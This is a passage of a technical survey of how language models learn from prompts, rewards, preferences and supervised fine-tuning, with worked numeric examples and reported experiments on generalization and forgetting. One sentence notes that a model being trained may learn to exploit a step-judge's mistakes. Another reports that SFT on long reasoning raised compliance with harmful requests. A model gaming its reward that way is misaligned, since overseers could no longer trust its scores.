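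The match shows that attention can carry out a gradient step. To test whether training leads to this, von Oswald and his colleagues trained small transformers on prompts of this kind, each made from a different random linear function. After training, one layer of linear attention made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. Networks with several layers behaved like several steps of an improved method that also rescales the inputs. The improvement matters because a single step at a fixed rate is crude. If the prompt had given 1 → 2 twice, the step above would have predicted 0.8 for an input of 2 instead of 4.

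Unlike chatbots, these networks trained only on regression problems, most of them had no softmax, and each token contained both an input and its answer. Deqing Fu and colleagues found that even on regression, transformers improved from layer to layer more like Newton's method than like gradient descent. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps.

The evidence from real language models is weaker still. Damai Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that examples in a prompt and fine-tuning on the same examples changed a model's internal activity in similar ways. Gilad Deutch and colleagues later found comparable similarity scores in untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt, so the scores are little evidence of how learning works. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi found that learning from a prompt and fine-tuning changed the predictions of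 a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights in different ways. They also objected that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, while the result of a gradient step on all of them together does not. That objection is weaker if each example gets its own step, because order then matters. For example, a delta-rule memory that stores 3 and then 5 returns 5, but it returns 3 if the order is reversed.

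Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. A learner that started from scratch and corrected its errors on random labels would have learned nothing useful. The examples may instead have helped the models recognize a task they had already learned in pretraining. But Jerry Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that larger models follow deliberately reversed labels more often than smaller ones, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation either.

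By 2026 much of the research had moved from looking for gradient steps in ordinary transformers to designing layers that take them. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) describes linear attention as one gradient step on all the stored key-value pairs and DeltaNet as one step per pair. Both only approximate the matrix with the lowest total squared error. To reach that matrix exactly, a layer has to adjust each step for the keys it has already stored. For example, when the values 3 and 5 arrive in turn under the same key, the adjusted write strengths are 1 and then ½, so the memory ends up holding 4, the average of the two values.

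If the true weights do not drift, the exact update has the same form as the Kalman filter that Dayan and Kakade used to explain backward blocking. It is slow to compute, so Tumma and colleagues keep only a separate adjustment for each component of the key. Their layers learn more slowly about familiar components, as the filter does about familiar cues. However, they do not reproduce backward blocking, because the weights for an absent component never change. The simplified version still improved recall and language modelling in models with 340 million and 1 billion weights. An average is not always useful, however. If a character moves from Paris to Rome, the memory should store Rome as the character's location.

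A DeltaNet layer takes a gradient step because its designers wrote one into the update, so it does not show how an ordinary transformer learns from a prompt. Even in DeltaNet, the step reduces an error on values that the network computed for itself. The layer's equation does not show whether many such steps add up to gradient descent on the user's task, such as sorting film reviews.

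## Learning from rewards, from REINFORCE to language models, 1992–2026

A reward, such as a customer's rating of one of the courier firm's estimates, does not include a target from which to subtract the network's output. To train a network on rewards, the program needs another way to compute an error signal.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described REINFORCE, a family of learning rules for networks whose units make random choices. On average, these rules move the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. A language model makes a random choice every time it samples a token, so the same rules apply to it.

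### From a score to an error signal

Suppose a model chooses among three options with softmax probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The third option is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The expected reward is

J = Σₐ pₐRₐ

where pₐ is the probability of option a and Rₐ is its reward. Here J is 0.1. If the logit of option i rises slightly, softmax changes the probability of option a at the rate pₐ(1[a = i] − pᵢ), where 1[a = i] is 1 if a and i are the same option and 0 otherwise. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

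∂J/∂zᵢ = Σₐ pₐ × Rₐ(1[a = i] − pᵢ)

The pₐ at the front makes this an average over the model's own choices. The program does not need to know the reward of every option. It can let the model choose one, observe the reward R, and change each logit by

Δzᵢ = η R (1[i was chosen] − pᵢ)

This estimate of the gradient is noisy but correct on average, like the single-example slope that Widrow and Hoff used. In a deep network, backpropagation carries these changes from the logits down to the weights, and Williams showed how to combine it with REINFORCE.

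If the model chooses the third option, the errors on the three logits are −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9, the same as if a label had named that option. But the model chooses it only 10 percent of the time, and otherwise it gets no reward and there is no update. The average update is therefore (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), which is the label's update multiplied by 0.1, the model's chance of success.

In practice, the rule so far can produce very noisy updates. Suppose the rewards were 11 for the right option and 10 for the wrong ones. Choosing the first option, which is wrong, would then change the logits by +3, −2 and −1, making that option more probable. The average update would still be (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), but a single update could be more than 30 times as large, and the noise would cancel only over a great many samples.

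The remedy is to subtract the expected reward from the reward an output received before computing the update. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the errors 1[i was chosen] − pᵢ average to zero. With an expected reward of 0.1 in the original example, the updates are as follows.

| Option chosen | How often | Advantage | Changes in the three logits |
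|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | −0.1 | −0.03, +0.02, +0.01 |
| Second | 20% | −0.1 | +0.07, −0.08, +0.01 |
| Third | 10% | +0.9 | −0.63, −0.18, +0.81 |
| Average | | | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 |

The model now also learns a little from failures. A failure shows only which option to avoid, so the probability that option loses goes to the others in proportion to what they already had. When the first option fails, the second therefore gains twice as much as the third, even though the second is also wrong.

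The update multiplies two differences. The first, called the advantage, is the reward minus the expected reward. The second is the model's choice minus its probabilities, which is the error from next-token prediction with the model's own choice used as the target. The advantage determines how far the update moves the model towards that choice or away from it.

Some systems train a second network to predict the expected reward, often using the temporal-difference error from the theory of animal learning. REINFORCE attracted little attention in the 1990s because it learned much more slowly than methods with such a predictor. It became practical for language models largely because pretraining had already made good answers fairly likely.

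### Supervised fine-tuning as a weighted reward

In the worked example, dividing each rewarded update by the probability of the chosen option, here 0.1, would make the average reward update equal the update from the label. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this for whole answers in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They show that SFT has the same gradient as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability of that answer.

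Wu and colleagues regard dividing by the reference answer's probability as a fault. They argue that the weight becomes very large when the answer is improbable, which destabilizes training and makes the model fit rare examples too closely. This description can mislead, because the weight is large only to cancel the small chance of sampling the answer. The label's error on the correct token is one minus the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. It is 0.9 when the probability is 0.1 and 0.999 when the probability is 0.001. SFT keeps correcting improbable answers, while the average reward update for them is close to zero.

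Wu and colleagues remove the weight by multiplying the loss on each token by the model's current probability of that token, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. They call this method dynamic fine-tuning, or DFT. In the three-option example, the label's update becomes (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09). A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9 percent on five sets of mathematics problems before fine-tuning, 18.0 percent after SFT on 100,000 worked solutions, and 31.6 percent after DFT on the same solutions.

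But on questions about facts from Wikipedia, SFT raised a model's score from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. This is because the model gives a low probability to facts it does not know, so DFT shrinks the errors it needs to learn them. If the correct name has a probability of 0.001, its error is 0.999 under SFT but only about 0.001 under DFT.

DFT also differs from the policy gradient that motivated it. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, a true policy gradient would scale the update by the probability of the whole answer, about 0.00003, which is too small for the model to learn from. DFT instead scales each token's error by that token's own probability, 0.9. When Wu and colleagues tried weighting by the probability of the whole answer, the average score was 15.8 percent, slightly below the model's score before fine-tuning.

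More basically, the equivalence requires a reward that accepts only the reference answer, whereas a check of the final result accepts any correct solution. Suppose the second and third options are both correct. The expected reward is 0.3, and the average reward update is (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07), which raises both correct options. Training on a label that names the third still gives (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), which lowers the second even though it is correct.

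*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and policy-gradient training by splitting the policy gradient into successes and failures. If p is the chance of success, successes contribute with a weight of p(1 − p), which is their frequency, p, times their advantage, 1 − p. The signal therefore approaches zero as p does. SFT replaces the model's own correct answers with a reference answer that is always available, a substitution that Wen and colleagues say is "not an algebraic identity".

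One variant of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) multiplies the loss on each reference answer by 1 − p, where p is the model's chance of answering the question correctly, estimated from two sampled answers. A question that the model fails twice gets full weight, one it answers correctly once gets half, and one it answers correctly twice gets none. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 56.4 percent before further training, 52.2 after ordinary SFT, 57.4 after the weighted version and 59.4 after reinforcement learning.

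DFT and Wen's method both come from comparing SFT with a policy gradient, but they tend to weight the training data in opposite ways. DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while Wen's method gives more weight to questions the model cannot answer. They measure different things, so both could help, but the comparison with reinforcement learning evidently does not determine how to weight the labels.

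Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit SFT and several reinforcement learning methods into one formula and conclude that the two kinds of training do not conflict. Their gradients can be added together, but they can still push the probability of a particular answer in opposite directions. In the example with two correct options, one gradient raises the probability of the second option and the other lowers it.

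### Error signals from human comparisons

Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no automatic check. People can judge the results, but one person may give a 6 to an answer that another would give an 8. Developers therefore usually show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better.

A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is a network, typically a language model with a single number as its output, and it treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the human choice:

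probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so the error is 1 minus that probability. Suppose a person prefers A, but the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. Its probability for A is 0.27, and the error is 0.73. Training pushes A's score up and B's score down, each with an error of 0.73.

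The comparison is thus a label that the reward model learns to predict. The language model gets only the reward model's score, which rates its output without giving a correct answer. OpenAI popularized this arrangement in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

A language model can find answers that the reward model overrates, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. With this penalty, the best possible model gives answer y a probability proportional to

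π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes e times as probable as the other at β = 1 and about 7.4 times as probable at β = 0.5.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around in 2023 to obtain direct preference optimization. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best model. As Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, explain, it equals

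r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

where π(y) is the trained model's probability for the answer. The constant is the same for all complete answers to one request, so it cancels when the program compares two of them. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or any sampling.

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both answers have the same implicit reward and the error is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose that after some training, the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 2, a gap of 3 between the two changes. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability of the human choice is 1/(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57, so the error is still 0.43. It falls to 0.05 only when the gap reaches about 30. A smaller β lets DPO move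 the model further before the error becomes small. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.01, which would require a gap of about 300 for the same error.

DPO's error signal has a clear target, but it depends only on the difference in probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland observed that both answers can become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Ordinary DPO also keeps using the pairs it began with, while a reward model can score new answers as the language model changes.

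Wang and colleagues argue that SFT also learns an implicit reward of this kind. In their derivation, the penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes a constant and doesn't affect the gradient, so only the learning rate limits how far SFT moves the model. They therefore suggest a lower learning rate. In one test, this raised the model's win rate after a later round of DPO from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. The theoretical claim is weaker than it sounds, because the formula assigns an implicit reward to any change in the model's probabilities, whatever caused it.

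### Comparing answers within a group

If a task has an automatic check, the reward model is unnecessary, but the program still needs an expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method from 2017 that developers used for much of the early work with language models, trains a separate network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, avoids this by having the model answer each question several times. The group's average reward serves as the expected reward, and the advantage of answer j is

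Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38, so rare successes have a greater effect. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer has −2.65.

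If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in 43 percent of groups when the model answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, and in 92 percent when it does so 1 percent of the time. Developers therefore choose questions of medium difficulty, or first use SFT or more pretraining to make success more likely. Lv and colleagues switch methods for each question, training on a reference solution when the model's own answers rarely succeed and using reinforcement learning when they succeed more often.

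Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so training programs often make several updates with one batch. By the later updates, the model has changed slightly since it wrote the answers. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 counts 1.5 times as much. Because large corrections are unreliable, PPO and GRPO stop raising or lowering a token's probability once this ratio has moved too far in that direction. In their GRPO runs, Wen and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28, so a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 would get no further increase from that batch.

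### One score for thousands of tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The policy gradient for the whole answer is the advantage times the sum of the errors at all positions. In GRPO, every token of a correct answer therefore gets the same advantage, including commas, false starts and wrong steps that the model later corrected. Lv and colleagues note that most methods for language models assign advantages to whole sequences.

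Credit assignment is the problem of working out which choices were responsible for the reward. Backpropagation can compute how each weight affected the probability of each token, but it cannot trace the reward back through the choice of tokens, because the program has a score only for the text that the model wrote.

The policy gradient relies on averages instead. If all eight answers begin with the same words, the advantages for that first step cancel, since 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is zero apart from rounding. A first step that appears in both correct answers and no others gets a total of +3.46. This is the right result, but chance can produce a wrong one. If a mistaken first step appears in two answers, and one of them recovers from the mistake and reaches the correct result, that step gets 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, so the update makes the mistake more likely. With more samples, the average would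 eventually reflect that answers beginning this way usually fail.

Later steps are harder to compare because the text before them differs from one answer to the next. Learning then depends on the network responding similarly to similar passages, so that the effects of a useful step add up across many answers while those of irrelevant wording cancel out.

Developers can give a model feedback closer to each choice it makes. A process reward scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. A separate network can also predict the final reward from a partial answer, which would show where the expected reward rose or fell. Both approaches require a reliable way to judge unfinished work, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

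### How much can one bit teach?

When a single score covers a whole answer, a reward should teach a model very little per token. John Schulman and his colleagues estimated how much in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. The update from one answer is the advantage multiplied by a gradient that depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so only the advantage contains information about what the task rewards. For a pass-or-fail check, that is at most about one bit. In one of their experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, so the rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits in total.

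If so, training should need few adjustable parameters. Schulman's group tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the lowest setting, these are a single column and a single row. This gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights about 3 million trainable parameters. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the rank-1 version matched the accuracy of training all the weights, within the noise of the experiment. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

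The experiment fits the argument but does not prove it, since rank 1 would also be enough if the task required only a small change in behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (February 2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. They combined fixed random matrices, trained only the numbers that set how much of each to add, and shared those numbers across layers. Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised the score of a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights from 76 to 91 percent on grade-school word problems. SFT with 13 numbers reached 83 percent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and SFT reached 84 percent.

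The model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so it received up to 90,000 bits of feedback. The 13 numbers could store only 208 bits. The model therefore needed to learn far less information for this test than the rewards supplied, even by the pessimistic count.

But the size of the improvement is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score on these problems as 88.2 percent, a figure Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. Much of the rise from 76 percent may therefore reflect the format of the answers or how they were tested. The results on harder tests are more convincing. On the 500 problems from MATH, training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6 to 74.6 percent, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 78.2 percent.

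Llama models responded much less to tiny updates, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Their SFT runs, they add, used answers the model had not written. The difference between 91 and 83 percent could therefore come partly from the source of the text rather than the type of feedback.

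A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely, and most training gets less than that per answer. The table compares the information from a pass-or-fail result with the information from learning the correct answer to a question with a single correct option.

| Chance of success | Average bits from pass or fail | Bits from being told the answer |
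|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

A model that knows less has more to learn from a label but learns less from a reward. A model that started from random weights would almost never write a correct program, so it would learn almost nothing from its rewards. This is a strong reason to expect reinforcement learning to build on abilities that the pretrained model already shows at least occasionally.

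In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated that each token still provides about 3 bits of new information late in pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit, and a model working on a task that takes a person about an hour and a half might write a million. By this count, reinforcement learning on the longest tasks provides about a millionth as much information for the same amount of computation.

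Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits, that scores for partial success could supply more than one bit, and that learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of little use. His best guess is that the shortage of information reduces breadth more than depth. Pretraining improves a model at thousands of tasks nobody had in mind, while rewards improve it mostly at the tasks the developers chose. The guess is plausible, but counting bits cannot establish it, because the count does not measure how far a learned change carries over to other tasks.

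The success of reinforcement learning is also hard to explain by counting bits. It sometimes improves a model noticeably within tens of updates, which continued pretraining rarely does, probably because the bits in a reward concern the right objective. Most of what a model learns from predicting a solution token by token concerns wording, notation and the author's habits, and the loss does not distinguish these from the steps that made the solution correct. Morris and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of signal and noise. Across many samples, features that matter for the reward correlate with it, while the effects of other features cancel out.

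If a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment to do a task well, a few relevant bits of information from rewards may be enough to find it. This would explain why rewards work well on a strong language model and poorly on an untrained one, which has to learn everything from them. It would also make the training just before reinforcement learning more important, since that training can bring the model close enough for a few bits to be enough.

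Wu and colleagues tested one part of this reasoning. They had a Qwen model answer 100,000 mathematics questions four times each and kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers. Ordinary SFT on these answers gave an average score of 24.0 percent, while GRPO gave 32.0 percent. SFT received far more bits, since it had an error for every token, but it did not receive more relevant information. The model had written the answers itself, so the only new information they carried about the task was that they had passed the check. GRPO also learned from failures and from fresh answers as the model improved.

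Training with DFT on the same 140,000 answers gave a score of 35.4 percent, 11 points higher than SFT. The number of relevant bits was also the same, and the two methods differed only in how they weighted the errors. The number of bits limits what a model can learn from rewards, but in this case the training rule determined how much of that information the model could use.

### A teacher's score for every token

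On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses, has a teacher model score every token of the student's own answer instead of giving the whole answer a single score. In a common version, the score for a token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives the three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as before, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first option scores −1.95, the second −0.69 and the third +2.08. The program uses these scores as advantages in the same REINFORCE update. An answer of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores, so the update can penalize a bad step even if the final answer is right.

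A program that compares the full vocabularies, as DeepSeek's does, does not have to wait for the student to choose the third option. It can compute the average update over all three choices at once, which here is (−0.46, +0.12, +0.34). The push towards the correct option is nearly four times as strong as the average from a pass-or-fail reward, which was +0.09, and it has no sampling noise. (The second option rises at first, even though the teacher considers it less likely than the student does, because it takes some of the probability that the first one loses. It falls again as the student approaches the teacher.)

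This also provides a training signal when every answer in a group fails. The teacher can mark where a failed solution went wrong, whereas GRPO would give all eight answers an advantage of zero. The student also gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which SFT on the teacher's answers doesn't provide.

The teacher's scores can be misleading, however. A token can get a low score because it leads to a sound method that the teacher seldom uses, and the scores may be unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. The update does not check whether the answer is correct, so the student needs another signal to surpass the teacher, such as a test that a new solution can pass even if the teacher would never have written it.

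## Experiments comparing supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, 2025–2026

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) usually differ in three ways. RL uses a reward instead of reference answers, trains on answers the current model generates, and makes low-scoring answers less likely, using them as negative examples. An experiment that changes all three can show which method did better, but not which of the differences was responsible.

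The result of the comparison also depends on what the experimenters measure. They can test whether a fine-tuned model handles a changed version of its task, whether it keeps its old skills, or whether it solves problems it could not solve before.

### Rules that change after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights, which reads text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to answer with compass directions such as "north" during training and with turns such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

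Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rule.

| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
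| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from photographs | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

A score of 1.3 percent is worse than random turns would achieve, which suggests the model kept giving compass directions despite the new instructions. RL also did better when the pictures changed. Training on black cards raised the RL model's success rate on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 percent but lowered the SFT model's to 13.7 percent.

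Much of RL's gain in the card game depended on feedback from a checking program, which replied to each attempt so that the model could revise its answer. RL raised the score under the changed rule by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round and the same amount of computation.

The success of RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model's answers were so rambling that the program could not extract anything to score, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the changed rule.

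In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qihan Ren, Wang and colleagues replied that SFT can generalize if the training is long enough, the data are good and the model is strong. (Qihan Ren is not the Ren who studied how one example affects other answers.) They pointed out that Chu's group had trained without long written reasoning. They trained on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger model, keeping only those with the right final answer.

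After one pass through the data, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights was much better at mathematics but had improved little or become worse at several other tasks. With further passes, many of the scores on those other tasks fell and then rose above their starting level. The table gives the percentage scores after eight passes for this data and three alternatives.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
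|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the arithmetic game improved the model's performance in programming and science, though the game contains neither. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits from the reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try another method. Weaker models gained little from the same kind of data and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

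Repetition also helped. With the number and size of updates held equal, models scored 59.9 percent on the science test after eight passes over 2,500 problems, compared with 46.8 percent after one pass over 20,000. But training on the long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after they had reasoned that the answer was "for educational purposes". Training without the reasoning reduced safety much less.

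These results show that SFT can generalize, but not that it generalizes as well as RL, because Ren and colleagues did not train matching models with RL. Qwen3-32B, the larger model that generated the solutions, had been trained with RL, so the student models may have learned behavior that came from RL.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the training data, filtering the SFT examples for models that read images to try to close the gap with RL. GRPO already filters its data to some extent, because questions that the model always or never gets right provide no training signal. Longer training and better examples involve no reward, on-policy answers or negative examples, so the type of feedback cannot explain all of the reported difference in generalization.

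### How much SFT makes models forget

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the original models. The fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower on general skills. Eight models fine-tuned on mathematics improved their scores on a competition from 11.3 to 56.0 percent, but their scores on a test of following instructions fell from 71.3 to 52.7 percent. A model trained to estimate the nutrients in a described meal responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

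One remedy for forgetting is to show the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then writes the final reply. With the mathematics models, this method scored 53.8 percent on the competition and 69.8 percent on instruction following. It works around the forgetting without reversing it, and it requires two models to answer every question.

Forgetting can continue after a model has almost stopped improving at its new task. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during SFT on mathematics problems.

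| Updates | Mathematics | School science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| 500 | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| 2,000 | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

The last 3,000 updates raised the mathematics score by 1.2 points and lowered the science score by 4.3. Over the same period, the loss kept falling on the training solutions but rose on unseen reference solutions. The model was getting more final answers right in mathematics while becoming worse at predicting how someone else would write the solution. It was probably memorizing the wording of its training examples.

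### Staying close to the original model

A fair comparison of forgetting requires models that have learned the new task equally well, because a model that learned nothing would forget nothing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) therefore compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different settings. The experiments used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights for mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model for picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the original model. RL left the old skills almost unchanged, while SFT lost more of them as it improved at the new task, most sharply in mathematics.

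They explain the difference by how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σᵧ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability for output y and π(y) is the fine-tuned model's. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a KL of 0.02, and moving to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, so a developer could monitor it without testing every old skill.

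A small image network provided a cleaner test. After learning about digits and clothing, it was trained to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different ways of answering were equally accurate. SFT used one arbitrary choice of correct labels, while RL rewarded any correct label. A curve based on KL explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while no measure of weight change explained more than 58 percent. For the language models, KL explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

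Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which perfectly accurate labels would require the smallest KL. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with RL did about as well as RL itself. Retention therefore does not require a reward or negative examples in the update, as long as the targets are close to what the model would already say. (Someone still has to find such targets, which is hard for a language model.)

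RL may find solutions close to the original model because it learns from the model's own samples. In the earlier example, the model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second and third are correct. Keeping only the correct samples changes the probabilities to 0, 0.67 and 0.33, which preserves the model's two-to-one preference for the second option over the third. This distribution is the closest to the original of all those that are always correct. A label that names the third option instead pulls the model towards 0, 0 and 1.

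"Closest" here means having the smallest reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new model's outputs. It is 1.20 for the filtered samples and 2.30 for the label. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized policy gradient reaches the closest solution by this measure. Their forgetting result uses forward KL, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the image network. Real gradient steps preserve the model's preferences only roughly. In this example, the average reward update raises the second logit more than the third, which strengthens the model's existing preference for the second output over the third.

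To separate on-policy answers from negative examples, they trained models on the science questions with four methods.

| Method | Source of the answers | Negative examples | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current model | No | Low |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | High |
| SFT | Outside sources | No | High |

The second method weights correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's latest correct answers. SimPO is related to DPO. Retention depended on the source of the answers, not on negative examples. This contradicts Song Lai and colleagues, who had attributed RL's retention to negative examples. But the comparison covers only one task, and both on-policy methods used a reward to select correct answers, so it cannot show what the reward contributed.

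In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen and colleagues also attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data, based on experiments with Llama and Qwen models. Plain REINFORCE could resist forgetting as well as GRPO, so the way a method computes the advantage mainly affected how much the model improved. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused less, and generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training data could also reduce forgetting.

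The KL explanation does not easily account for the severe forgetting. The original model's correct answers are samples from the always-successful distribution nearest to that model, so they should be ideal targets. Repeated passes over a limited set may have taught the model those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Training on newly sampled answers would prevent this.

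The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relates the account in *Retaining by Doing* to the two directions of KL divergence. The SFT loss averages over the training answers, so it penalizes the model for giving any of them a low probability, however unnatural they are for the model. RL averages over the model's own answers and can concentrate probability on the good ones.

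Khan and colleagues tested whether training a model on answers close to its own helps it keep old skills, even without any reward. They ran ordinary SFT, saved ten versions of the model along the way, and had each one answer the training questions. They then trained a fresh copy on a mix of these answers and reference answers, with reference answers making up a quarter. They did not check whether the model-written answers were correct. The new model kept more of its old skills than one trained with ordinary SFT, but fewer than one trained with RL.

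### Changing the weights on reference answers

If forgetting depends on how far the outputs move, reference answers should also work when the loss keeps the movement small. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, multiply the loss on each reference token by

q × [logit(0.93) − logit(q)]

where q is the model's current probability for the token and logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)). They replace negative values with zero. The constant 0.93 is close to the average probability that their models gave to tokens in their own correct answers. The table compares this weight with that of ordinary SFT and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which uses q itself.

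| Probability of the reference token | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
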